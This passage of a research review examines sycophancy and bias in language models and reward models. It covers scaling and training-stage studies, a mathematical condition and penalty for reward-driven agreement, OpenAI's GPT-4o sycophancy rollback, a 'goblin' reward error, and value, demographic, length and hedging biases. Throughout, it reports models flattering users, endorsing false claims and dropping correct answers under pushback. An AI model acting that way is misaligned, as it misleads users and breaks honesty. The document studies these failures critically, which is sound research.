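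One of the Anthropic paper's authors asked whether nostalgebraist had averaged the probability of the agreeing answer instead of counting how often it was the more likely one. Switching to the count made almost no difference. Ending the prompt with the words "I believe the best answer is" moved davinci to 56.7% and davinci-002 to 52.6%. Someone else asked whether Anthropic's zero-step model had already been tuned to behave like a polite assistant, but Perez said it had not. The most likely remaining explanation is the pretraining text, though nobody has tested this on the original models.

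Google's models behaved more like Anthropic's. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) found that agreement with the user on questions without a correct answer rose with size in PaLM models of up to 540 billion parameters, and rose further when the models were trained to follow instructions. Some of these models also endorsed plainly wrong sums to match the user. By contrast, *Perturbation Probing* (2026) reports that resistance to sycophancy grew roughly with the logarithm of size in five Qwen models of 2 to 14 billion parameters. Those models span three generations of training recipe, which may account for some of the trend.

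Whether larger language models agree with the user more or less than smaller ones depends on the model family and the test. There is less evidence for reward models. Fein and colleagues found that five current reward models switched from a correct choice to the user's wrong suggestion between 12% and 87% of the time, depending on the model and the questions.

### Which stage of training is responsible

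Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, later reran the opinion test on three families of models whose developers publish a copy after each stage of training. The table shows the percentage of answers that agree with the user, averaged over three topics. Supervised fine-tuning means training on example answers, before any training on preference pairs.

| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
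|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3, 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| OLMo 3, 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Tülu 3, 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |

These base models score well above neutral, unlike OpenAI's older ones. This may be because web text collected since 2022 contains a lot of chatbot output. Yang and colleagues also scored responses differently, leaving out those that took no clear side.

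On three sycophancy benchmarks, the models' scores before preference training were already at least 92% of their scores after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The largest late increase, 11.7 points for OLMo 3, came from a final round of reinforcement learning in which a program checked the answers.

This strongly challenges the view that human preferences are the main cause, but it is weak evidence about reward models. The preference stage in these model families used DPO or a similar method, with no separate reward model. The preferred answers in their training pairs also leaned towards sycophancy, by a measure based on the models' internal states. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that much of the supervised data came from larger commercial models that had already been through preference training. Some of the sycophancy they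 trace to example answers may therefore have started in another company's reward model.

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) argue that the dispute mixes up two behaviours. They gave multiple-choice questions to 13 models from five lineages, with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B". For each question they measured the model's lead, which is the log-odds of its own answer over the suggested one, and the push, which is how much the suggestion lowers that lead. A push of 3 overturns a lead of 2 but not a lead of 6. Two models can therefore be equally influenced by the user but change their answers at very different rates.

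Every base model already responded to claims in the prompt, and responded more when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. Later training mostly kept this ranking. Deference explains only part of the effect, since a sentence that merely mentioned option B had at least half the effect of a professor endorsing it.

The results were different when the user challenged an answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". Base models mostly kept their answers, while every fine-tuned model abandoned correct answers more often than its base model did. Preference training again had no consistent effect, reducing this behaviour in Tülu 3 and increasing it in OLMo 2.

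Yao and colleagues repeated the measurements on Llama and Qwen models of up to 72 billion parameters, and a claim in the prompt still swayed the answers at every size. Their distinction explains why Perez and colleagues could find sycophancy in base models while others found it only in chatbots. It doesn't explain the gap between Anthropic's and OpenAI's base models, which were given the same test.

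### When optimisation increases agreement

Shapira and colleagues work out when a fixed reward will make a policy more sycophantic. Take a prompt containing a false claim, and suppose the starting policy agrees with it with probability $p$. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$, the factor by which the ideal KL-penalised policy reweights an answer, over the starting policy's agreeing answers, and $m_0$ the average over its correcting answers. Adding up each group gives the new probability of agreement, $p'$:

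$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

Agreement rises exactly when $m_1 > m_0$. Shapira and colleagues' general condition is that agreement and $e^{r/\beta}$ have positive covariance under the starting policy.

Suppose every agreeing answer scores 0.24 more than every correcting one, the size of the largest effects in Sharma and colleagues' regression. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio $m_1/m_0$ is about 11. Optimization would then raise a policy's agreement rate from 30% to 83%, but a rate of 0.1% would rise only to about 1%. The same reward bias therefore does much less damage to a policy that almost never endorsed the false claim before optimization. A larger policy with more factual knowledge could endorse fewer false claims, even if the reward model is no better.

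When the KL penalty is strong, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$ and the condition reduces to comparing average scores. When the penalty is weak, the highest scores dominate. Suppose correcting answers all score 0, while 90% of agreeing answers score −0.2 and the other 10% score 0.8. The average agreeing answer scores −0.1, so the reward model seems to favour correction. With $\beta = 1$, $m_1/m_0$ is 0.96 and agreement falls slightly. With $\beta = 0.1$ it is about 298, and the policy agrees nearly all the time, which a developer who checked only the average scores would miss.

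Best-of-N behaves similarly. The change in the probability of agreement is

$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}\bigl(A,\,U^{N-1}\bigr)$$

where $A$ is 1 for an agreeing answer and 0 otherwise, and $U$ is the share of the starting policy's answers that score no higher than this one. As N grows, $U^{N-1}$ shrinks towards zero for all but the top answers.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models meet the condition. They added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, generated 64 answers to each that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with the reward models. The answers endorsing the mistake had a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. With best-of-N sampling, sycophancy rose with N on those prompts and fell on the rest.

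This helps explain the mixed results for Claude 2. If a reward model favours correction on most prompts but agreement on a sizeable minority, optimising against it can reduce sycophancy on one test and increase it on another. However, the answers in the scoring test were written for it, and a policy's own agreeing answers may be better or worse.

### The smallest sufficient penalty

Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction. They require that, on prompts with a false claim, the trained policy agrees no more often than the starting policy did. Among the policies that meet this requirement, they choose the one with the smallest KL divergence from the policy that ordinary training would have produced, to keep as much of the benefit of training as possible.

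The requirement concerns only the total probability of agreeing answers, so there is no reason to disturb the relative probabilities among them, or among the correcting answers. The closest policy just scales the whole agreeing group down. In terms of rewards, this means subtracting the same amount from the score of every agreeing answer:

$$\lambda = \max\Bigl\{0,\ \beta \log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\Bigr\}$$

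In the example with a constant advantage of 0.24, the penalty is exactly 0.24 and agreement returns to 30%. In the example with the long tail, the penalty is 0.57 when $\beta = 0.1$ and zero when $\beta = 1$. Calculating a penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so they also derive a version with a single penalty for all prompts, which holds agreement down only on average.

The proof assumes that the developer can tell when the user is wrong and when an answer agrees, neither of which is easy. An answer can endorse a claim by implication or by leaving out objections, and training may produce answers that agree without triggering the detector. If the penalty also applied when the user was right, it would teach the policy to contradict accurate statements. Shapira and colleagues did not train a policy with their correction, but they cite an earlier experiment by Papadatos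 and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy under best-of-N.

The correction also does not reduce the sycophancy already in the starting policy. If Yang and colleagues are right that most sycophancy is present before preference training, preventing an increase during that training would achieve little.

Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for replacing human labels with written rules or supervision by other models. But these replacements may also reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for values that would lead a language-model judge to do so, and found candidates such as empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on rubrics that emphasised these values. It agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than the same model trained on rubrics that played them down. The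 effect is modest, especially since they had picked the values to produce it. Values chosen at random moved agreement in both directions.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI first attributed this to too much focus on short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). It published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

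OpenAI trains its chat models on several weighted reward signals at once. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". It also believes that user feedback probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because such feedback can favour agreeable answers.

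This could happen without any change in the main signal. Suppose the main signal scores agreeing answers 0.5 lower than correcting ones, and the thumbs signal scores them 1.0 higher. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the combined reward is 0.2 higher for correcting answers. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it is 0.1 higher for agreeing ones. By Shapira and colleagues' condition, optimisation would then increase sycophancy instead of reducing it. OpenAI has not published the actual weights or scores.

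Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings also come from the people who wrote the prompts, and Shapira and colleagues expect this arrangement to produce the most sycophancy. Memory may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues have since found a broad effect in a test of 14 models. Placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven points.

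OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. A small share of users tried the new model in a trial and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the user trial had gone well.

The trial was poorly suited to revealing this bias. It relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, which partly repeated the signal the model had just been trained to optimize.

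The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to block launches over behaviour problems even when user trials look good.

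The case shows that a leading developer's reward can favour agreement strongly enough to change a product used by millions of people. A shortage of feedback probably wasn't the cause, given how many people use ChatGPT. The case doesn't show whether a larger reward model would have done better or worse, because OpenAI disclosed no sizes, changed several things together, and reported no smaller model trained on the same signals. OpenAI attributed the fault to which signals it combined and how it weighted them, and a bigger reward model would have fitted the thumbs data more closely.

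### A reward for goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a later reward error. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose, produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin". OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks and found that the reward meant to encourage this personality scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher in 76.2% of the datasets it checked. The reward was meant to favour playful language, presumably not these words in particular, but they had become an easy way to sound playful.

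OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but the habit grew by nearly the same proportion without them. Answers written by the models also went back into the example answers for supervised fine-tuning, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins in the data for GPT-5.5. That model never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 had. Anyone comparing its training stages, as Yang and colleagues did for open models, might have attributed the habit to the example answers, even though it began with a reward.

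## Values inherited from the base model: Llama and Gemma

A reward model can inherit preferences from its base model that are not in its training pairs. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) isolated these preferences by swapping the base model between Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama while keeping the human-labelled pairs and the training recipe fixed. The Gemma reward models favoured words about relationships more than the Llama reward models did, and the Llama reward models favoured words about individual achievement more.

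### Scoring every possible one-word answer

The method, exhaustive token search, comes from *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had the reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens and Llama 3's about 128,000, including word fragments, pieces of code and emoji. Because every token is ranked, the results don't depend on which answers the researchers thought to test.

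Two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, ranked single words very differently. The one built on Gemma, with 2 billion parameters, gave its highest scores to versions of "love". The one built on Llama, with 3 billion, scored "freedom" highest, at 3.36. "LOVE" in capitals scored 3.25, which gives "freedom" only a 53% chance of being preferred over it. Lower-case "love" scored 2.28, which raises the chance to 75%. Single words are therefore weak evidence about values, and comparing groups of words is safer.

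The Gemma model gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence, while the Llama model gave its lowest scores mostly to fragments of code. Both models also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups. Christian and colleagues suspect that this comes from the preference data, because such words may appear disproportionately often in rejected answers.

One study compared ten reward models from the RewardBench leaderboard. Base model alone explained about a quarter of the variation in how similar two models' rankings were, but little of that effect remained once the regression also included leaderboard position. The regression can't cleanly separate the effects of base model and leaderboard position, because the three highest-placed of the ten models were all built on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma.

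### Agency and communion

Christian and colleagues (2026) took their word groups from psychology. Agency covers the pursuit of individual goals, with words such as "freedom", "success" and "ability". Communion covers relationships with others, with words such as "love", "family" and "friendship". An existing dictionary lists word stems for both. The researchers completed the stems by hand because a computer would have turned "win" into "winter". This produced 963 words, including 162 nouns.

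They used the nouns to test ten leading reward models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama, with 54 versions of the question. Half asked for the best thing and half for the worst. The negative questions guard against mistaking the effect of word frequency for a preference. The 2025 paper had found that many reward models give common words higher scores, which could be left over from the base model's training to predict text. A word that scores highly only because it is common should do so whatever the question, but if the score depends on what the word stands for, a word ranked high among the best things should rank low among the worst.

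Agency and communion passed this test. On positive questions, Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma reward models did, and communion words lower. Both differences reversed on negative questions. The effect size, measured by Cohen's $d$ (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation), was between 0.40 and 0.43. If the ranks were normally distributed, a random draw from the higher group would rank above one from the lower group about 61% of the time.

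A dictionary of moral words gave less clear results. On positive questions, Llama models ranked words for authority and fairness higher, while Gemma models ranked words for care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care reversed on negative questions. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, so they may reflect familiarity with the words more than moral values.

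Llama reward models favor agency only relative to Gemma models. Llama models had an average of 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, while Gemma models had 5 and 0. Since the question has no correct answer, the comparison can show that the two families differ, but not which one is biased.

Size may confound the comparison in this sample. Three of the four Gemma reward models have 27 billion parameters, and none of the Llama ones has more than 8 billion. The ten models therefore can't show how the difference changes with size or whether base model explains all of it. Size is an unlikely explanation, though, given the matched pair from one developer and the reward models that Christian and colleagues later trained themselves.

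### The same difference before preference training

If the difference comes from the base models, it should be visible in the words they are likely to write. Christian and colleagues asked Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (3 billion) the same 54 questions and ranked 82 agency and communion nouns by the log probability each model gave them. The pattern matched that of the reward models, including the reversal on negative questions. It appeared in both the pretrained-only versions and the instruction-tuned versions, from which developers usually build reward models.

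They also wanted to know whether agency and communion stood out among all the differences between the two models. Any two language models define an implicit reward, which is the log-ratio of the probabilities they give an answer. Ranking all tokens by this ratio mostly favors irrelevant ones, because the ratio can be large even when both probabilities are tiny. If one model gives a token a probability of one in a trillion and the other one in a million, the log-ratio is 13.8, although neither model is likely to write it. A word whose probability rises from 0.1 to 0.4 has a log-ratio of only 1.39.

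Their solution is the mixture-weighted log-ratio (MWLR), which multiplies the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

$$\mathrm{MWLR} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

Here $p$ is the first model's probability for the token and $q$ is the second's. For the word whose probability goes from 0.1 to 0.4, the average is 0.25 and the score is 0.25 × 1.39, or about 0.35. The junk token scores about 0.000007. Swapping the models changes 0.35 to −0.35, so the ranking reverses. Weighting by only one model's probability, as the KL divergence does, would give the word 0.14 in one direction and −0.55 in the other.

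To check the measure, they fine-tuned Gemma to answer such questions with one of ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". When they compared the fine-tuned model with the original, those words had the ten highest MWLR scores.

They then compared the unaltered Gemma and Llama models across the 85,517 tokens in both vocabularies. "Freedom" scored highest, making it the word most characteristic of Llama. "Love" was the second most characteristic of Gemma, after a markdown symbol for bold text. The calculation didn't use the categories of agency and communion, so this is good evidence that they mark one of the largest differences between the two models, at least for this question.

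### A gap that grows with the size of the language model

Christian and colleagues repeated the comparison for instruction-tuned Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and Gemma 2 models with 2 to 27 billion. In all 21 pairings, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love". For every Llama model, the gap between the two words grew with the size of the Gemma model. It also grew with the size of the Llama model in all but one case. The table shows the scores for the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 compared with each size of Gemma.

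| Gemma 2 model | "Freedom" | "Love" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 0.50 | −0.39 | 0.89 |
| 9B | 0.83 | −0.62 | 1.45 |
| 27B | 1.29 | −0.64 | 1.94 |

The growth in the score may exaggerate how much Gemma changes with size. The Llama model is the same in every row, so the rising score for "Freedom" means that larger Gemma models give the word less probability. Suppose Llama gives it 0.4. If Gemma's probability falls from 0.01 to 0.001, the score rises from 0.76 to 1.20, even though Gemma's answer changes in fewer than one case in a hundred. The MWLR removes tokens that neither model would write, but it remains sensitive to how unlikely a word is for one model when the other writes it often.

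More importantly, these comparisons are all between language models writing answers. A reward model has a new output layer and has been through preference training, and either could shrink or enlarge the gap. The result makes it unlikely that choosing a larger base model would remove the difference, but it doesn't establish that larger reward models inherit more of it. Christian and colleagues trained reward models with only 2 and 3 billion parameters, and left the effect of size to future work.

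### How many preference pairs it takes

In their training experiments, the researchers varied the data instead. They started reward models from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma and the 3-billion-parameter Llama and kept all the training settings the same. They trained some models on about 77,000 Skywork pairs and others on between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from a separate collection called Unified Feedback. They trained each model for two passes through its data and saved a copy every 1,000 steps.

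On the Skywork data, the gap between the Gemma and Llama models was widest at the start of training. It narrowed over the first four checkpoints and stabilised about a third of the way through training, but did not close. The words whose scores changed most show the two models moving closer together. The Gemma model's score for "choice" rose, while its scores for "neighbors" and "volunteers" fell. The Llama model's scores for "marriages" and "families" rose, while its scores for "accuracy" and "decision" fell.

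The amount of data mattered more than its source. With about 100,000 pairs, the difference between the final Gemma and Llama models had mostly disappeared. This seems to conflict with the plateau, since most of the training on Skywork pairs did not narrow the gap. Perhaps new pairs help where further training on similar ones doesn't. The discrepancy may also be due to chance, because the comparison appears to rest on a single training run for each amount of data. Repeating the runs with different random seeds would show how reliable the 100,000 figure is.

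Two further results suggest that it is not a general threshold. Christian and colleagues also trained reward models from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, and these favoured communion even more strongly than Gemma did. On the Skywork data, Qwen's preference for communion did not weaken and may have grown. After 106,000 pairs, Qwen still differed from both Gemma and Llama.

The other result comes from GRMs, reward models that other researchers built on Gemma and Llama. They were trained on more than 630,000 pairs and still showed a striking gap. Their training method adds a term to the loss, called a regulariser, that preserves the model's ability to generate text. This term may also preserve the associations behind the gap, so the GRMs are weak evidence about the effect of the number of pairs alone. They do show that the training method can matter more than a sixfold increase in data.

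In the main experiments, Christian and colleagues used low-rank adaptation, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. Training all the weights might have removed more of the inherited preference. They also tested only one-word answers and did not train a policy, so it is unknown how far the preference would carry into ordinary conversation. The 2025 paper did find similar patterns in a search for high-scoring answers of several tokens.

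### Demographic prefixes and the case for the data

In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about where bias comes from. They tested whether a reward model's choice changes when an answer begins with a short statement such as "I am a woman." or "I am black." Their preference pairs came from HH-RLHF and four Reddit advice forums, where upvotes determined which comment counted as preferred. Unlike most reward models, theirs took both answers as input together.

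The first measure, auto-influence, is based on the model's choices between two copies of the same answer that differ only in their prefix. An unbiased model should choose each prefix half the time, so auto-influence is the distance from 50%. The second measure, cross-influence, is how much the model's accuracy changes when the better answer has one prefix and the worse answer has another.

A reward model built on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and trained on a legal advice forum was tested on copies of the same answer with different prefixes. It chose the copy beginning "I am a woman." over the copy with no prefix 98.8% of the time, and over the copy beginning "I am a man." about 90% of the time. Its normal accuracy was 79%. Adding "I am a woman." to only the worse answer lowered its accuracy by 18 percentage points, and adding "I am black." lowered it by 15.

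Kumar and colleagues note that this preference runs against well-documented biases in favour of men and white people. But "I am a man." also beat no prefix in 93% of cases. The model may have learned that comments based on personal experience get upvotes, and gender may add to that effect.

They repeated the legal advice test with seven base models. The table gives the average distance from 50% and the average change in accuracy, both in percentage points.

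| Base model | Accuracy (%) | Gender: distance from 50% | Gender: accuracy change | Race: distance from 50% | Race: accuracy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350M | 70.6 | 43.9 | 4.2 | 32.2 | 2.4 |
| Flan-T5 Large | 79.5 | 47.9 | 11.0 | 48.4 | 12.3 |
| GPT-J, 6B | 79.5 | 41.7 | 13.9 | 38.0 | 12.5 |
| Falcon, 7B | 79.4 | 36.4 | 6.2 | 33.3 | 6.9 |
| Llama, 7B | 79.1 | 45.4 | 9.6 | 40.9 | 11.8 |
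| Llama 2, 7B | 79.1 | 44.1 | 5.3 | 36.6 | 5.4 |
| Llama 2, 13B | 81.9 | 37.4 | 5.8 | 33.5 | 7.7 |

The results for the two sizes of Llama 2 give little support to Kumar and colleagues' suggestion that larger models resist the bias better. Prefixes swayed the larger model less often when the answers were identical, but changed its accuracy slightly more. Every model in the table was heavily biased.

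The best evidence that the data affects the bias is that changing the data reversed preferences that changing the base model did not reverse. On all four Reddit forums, reward models from every base model analysed preferred "I am a woman." to both "I am a man." and no prefix. On HH-RLHF, where a language model wrote the answers, the reward models generally preferred no prefix, and "white" usually beat "black".

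Kumar and colleagues measured the base models' preferences before this training by showing them the same pairs and comparing the probabilities of replying "1" or "2". Each base model had its own pattern of preferences, which was consistent across datasets. For example, Flan-T5 strongly preferred "white" to "hispanic", and Falcon preferred the reverse. After training on the Reddit pairs, the reward models' preferences were similar to one another, especially for gender. The researchers conclude that these biases come mainly from preference training.

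Training could also remove much of the bias. Each training pair appeared in three copies with randomly chosen prefixes and the original label, so the prefix did not indicate which answer had won. A Llama 2 reward model trained on this data had little preference between genders, and prefixes changed its accuracy much less. Its ordinary accuracy barely fell. But it came to prefer answers without a prefix, which is defensible because a prefix such as "I am a man." adds nothing to legal advice. Training with racial prefixes also reduced the effect of gender prefixes, though by less.

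Later reward models also show demographic bias. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) tested the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from the Skywork V2 series and reports that its scores changed when the prompt mentioned a different group, even though the answer was identical. This may be harmless if the scores of all answers to a prompt change by the same amount. But reinforcement learning against this reward model also increased the differences in how a policy treated matched prompts, which a uniform change in scores could not do.

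### What the pairs leave open

The two sets of findings conflict less than their conclusions. Christian and colleagues also found that reward models moved closer together during training, and Kumar and colleagues found convergence mainly in the direction of the bias. In Kumar and colleagues' table, the average distance from 50% for gender still ranges from 36 to 48 points. Win rates, like skew, don't measure how strong each preference is, so reward models with similar win rates could still affect a KL-penalised policy very differently.

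The before-and-after comparison has another weakness, because the measurement changed along with the model. Before training, a preference was the probability that the model would write "1" or "2". Afterwards, it was the output of a new layer, trained on the same pairs in every reward model. Some of the variety before training may have come from how each base model responded to the question format.

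The remaining difference probably depends on what the preference pairs contain. The models evidently learned something about personal openings from Reddit votes, whatever their starting point. Few ordinary preference pairs depend on whether freedom matters more than love, so much of that ranking still comes from the base model after training. If this is right, a few thousand pairs that contrast agency with communion should remove the difference faster than 100,000 general ones. Christian and colleagues named targeted data as future work but did not try it.

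Experiments that vary the base model and the data together usually find that both affect the reward model. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compares how reward models rank answers written by eight language models. Reward models slightly favoured answers from their own base model or its relatives, whichever preference data they were trained on. Those trained on pairs that included answers from the model Tulu also ranked Tulu's answers higher. This test uses full-length answers, so it partly addresses a limitation of exhaustive token search, which uses one-word answers.

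Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, found much the same in policies. They trained Qwen and Llama on each of two preference datasets, using each of two training methods, then asked the models what a person should say about, for example, a friend's bad cake. Both models put more weight on being informative after training on UltraFeedback than after training on HH-RLHF, and Qwen put more weight on it than Llama did with either dataset. Most of the change came in the first quarter of training, and the two models generally did not converge.

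The base model seems to matter more for some other biases. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) trained each of two language models on the other's instruction data and measured 32 cognitive biases, such as anchoring on an irrelevant number. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. The main experiment used low-rank adaptation, but the result also held for versions of Llama 2 and Mistral whose developers had trained all the weights. These language models were trained on example answers, whereas reward models are trained on preferences. A direct test of the two explanations would measure demographic prefixes and agency words in one set of reward models, varying both the base model and the preference data.

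## Five current reward models compared by size, base model and training recipe

Few experiments vary one factor at a time, but some public reward models differ in only one respect. Fein and colleagues tested five models for the same set of biases. Three belong to the Skywork V2 series and share preference pairs and training settings. Two of these use Qwen3 base models, with 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, and the third uses the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. A fourth model, from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), uses the same Llama base model but a different training recipe. The fifth, released in 2023, is built on DeBERTa, an older language model, and differs from the others in size, base model and training recipe.

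Comparing the two Qwen models therefore shows the effect of size. The two 8-billion-parameter Skywork models show the effect of the base model, and the two Llama models show the effect of the recipe. Skywork used 26 million preference pairs. Its annotators checked some of them with search engines and other tools, and language models labelled others using similar human-checked pairs as examples. *RewardBench 2* describes AllenAI's recipe, which combines 270,000 pairs judged by GPT-4o with 80,000 from an earlier Skywork collection. A difference between the two Llama models could come from either the number of pairs or their quality.

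Most of the tests use four sets of questions with known answers: GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), PlausibleQA (general knowledge with believable wrong answers) and BigBench (a mixture of reasoning tasks). Because the answers are known, researchers can change an answer's wording while keeping its correctness fixed. However, the tests reveal little about how reward models score essays or personal advice.

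### A penalty for long solutions

To test for length bias, Fein and colleagues had a Llama chatbot solve each GSM8K problem 100 times and kept one correct and one incorrect solution per problem. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The chatbot then lengthened the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. A reward model with no length bias should score the correct solution above the incorrect one equally often whether the correct solution is the original or the longer version.

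| Reward model | Correct solution short (%) | Correct solution long (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | +34.2 |
| Skywork Qwen, 0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | −11.8 |
| Skywork Qwen, 8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | −13.9 |
| Skywork Llama, 8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | −7.5 |
| AllenAI Llama, 8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | −25.0 |

The DeBERTa model favors longer solutions. It performs at chance when the solutions are of similar length, and appears accurate only when the correct one is longer. The four newer models favor shorter solutions. AllenAI's model scores a short wrong solution above a long correct one in 44% of cases.

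Fein and colleagues call this overcorrection and attribute it to training data curated to remove the preference for verbosity. They may be right, but Skywork mainly selected pairs for reliable labels and AllenAI combined two existing collections, so neither recipe is obviously aimed at length. Some of the penalty may also be deserved, because the chatbot that nearly tripled the length of the solutions may have added faulty steps. The long solutions are single rewrites of the kind that Reber and colleagues warned about, and Fein and colleagues describe checking the short solutions but not the rewrites. But faulty rewrites are unlikely to explain why AllenAI's model loses over three times as much accuracy as Skywork's model on the same base.

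The direction of the bias also seems to depend on the task. Fein and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each of 512 general prompts from AlpacaEval and measured the correlation between score and length among the answers to each prompt. The average correlation was slightly positive for all three Skywork models (0.07 to 0.13) and slightly negative for AllenAI's (−0.06). The Skywork models, which penalised length in mathematics, therefore tended to give longer answers somewhat higher scores on these general prompts. This may be because the longer answers were better. If not, a flat bonus for length would correct the bias in mathematics but worsen the one on general prompts.

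### Hedging and stated confidence

The hedging test compares "The answer is 12" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 12". Fein and colleagues argue that a reward model that is accurate on the subject should rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct answer, then a hedged wrong answer, and a direct wrong answer last.

Hedging only the correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. Four of the five models lost between 22.6 and 30.6 points. The DeBERTa model lost 9.4, but it started at only about 50%, so its accuracy had little room to fall.

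The penalty for hedging hardly depended on whether the reward model could identify the correct answer. On GSM8K, the larger Qwen model preferred the direct version of a correct answer in 100% of cases when it had ranked that answer correctly, and in 99.7% when it had not. The penalty is therefore almost useless for judging how likely an answer is to be right. Fein and colleagues report that all the models prefer direct wrong answers to hedged ones, but in their appendix, AllenAI's model preferred the hedged wrong answer in 62.6% of cases on PlausibleQA, compared with 5.6% on GSM8K.

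A second test added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to the correct answer and recorded which label gave the highest score. A well-calibrated reward model would score "high" highest on questions it can answer and "low" highest on the others. The measure of calibration was Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. Skywork's Llama model had the highest correlation, at 0.35, and the DeBERTa model had a correlation of 0.00.

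### The order of options in the prompt

When a reward model scores answers separately, their order can't affect the scores, but the position of the matching option in the question still can. Fein and colleagues moved the correct option between positions A, B, C and D and measured accuracy at each. The standard deviation of accuracy across positions, averaged over the four question sets, was 22.3 points for the DeBERTa model and between 4.5 and 9.8 points for the others.

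Fein and colleagues also listed the options in an ordinary sentence. The DeBERTa model did better when the correct option came last, while the newer models did better when it came first. The effect varied greatly by benchmark. For Skywork's Llama model, the gap between first and last place was 24.3 points on GSM8K and zero on BigBench. Developers rarely use reward models on multiple-choice questions, but Fein and colleagues point out that a policy could learn the same preference for a position when following other instructions.

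### The style of particular language models

A reward model might also favour text that resembles the output of a particular language model. To measure this, Fein and colleagues took 4,800 answers to real users' prompts and calculated how probable each of ten language models found each answer. For model $m$, prompt $x$ and answer $y$,

$$s_m = \frac{\log P_m(y \mid x)}{\text{bytes in } y}, \qquad \Delta s_m = s_m - \operatorname{median}_{k \neq m}\, s_k$$

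Subtracting the median $s$ of the other nine models removes the effect of text that is likely under every model. If an answer has $s = -0.5$ under one model and the median is −0.7, then $\Delta s_m$ is 0.2 and the text is more typical of that model than of the others. The last step is to correlate $\Delta s_m$ with the reward.

The correlations were weak on average, about 0.1 in absolute value, which corresponds to roughly 1% of the variation in reward ranks. But all five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5 7B, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37, even though none was built on it.

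The appendix results suggest that the recipe affects these preferences more than the base model does. Across the ten language models, the correlations for the two 8-billion-parameter Skywork models differ by 0.05 on average, although one is built on Qwen and the other on Llama. The average difference between Skywork's and AllenAI's Llama-based models is 0.09. For example, Skywork's tends to give lower scores to text typical of Llama 2 7B (a correlation of −0.21), while AllenAI's scores are almost uncorrelated with it (0.01).

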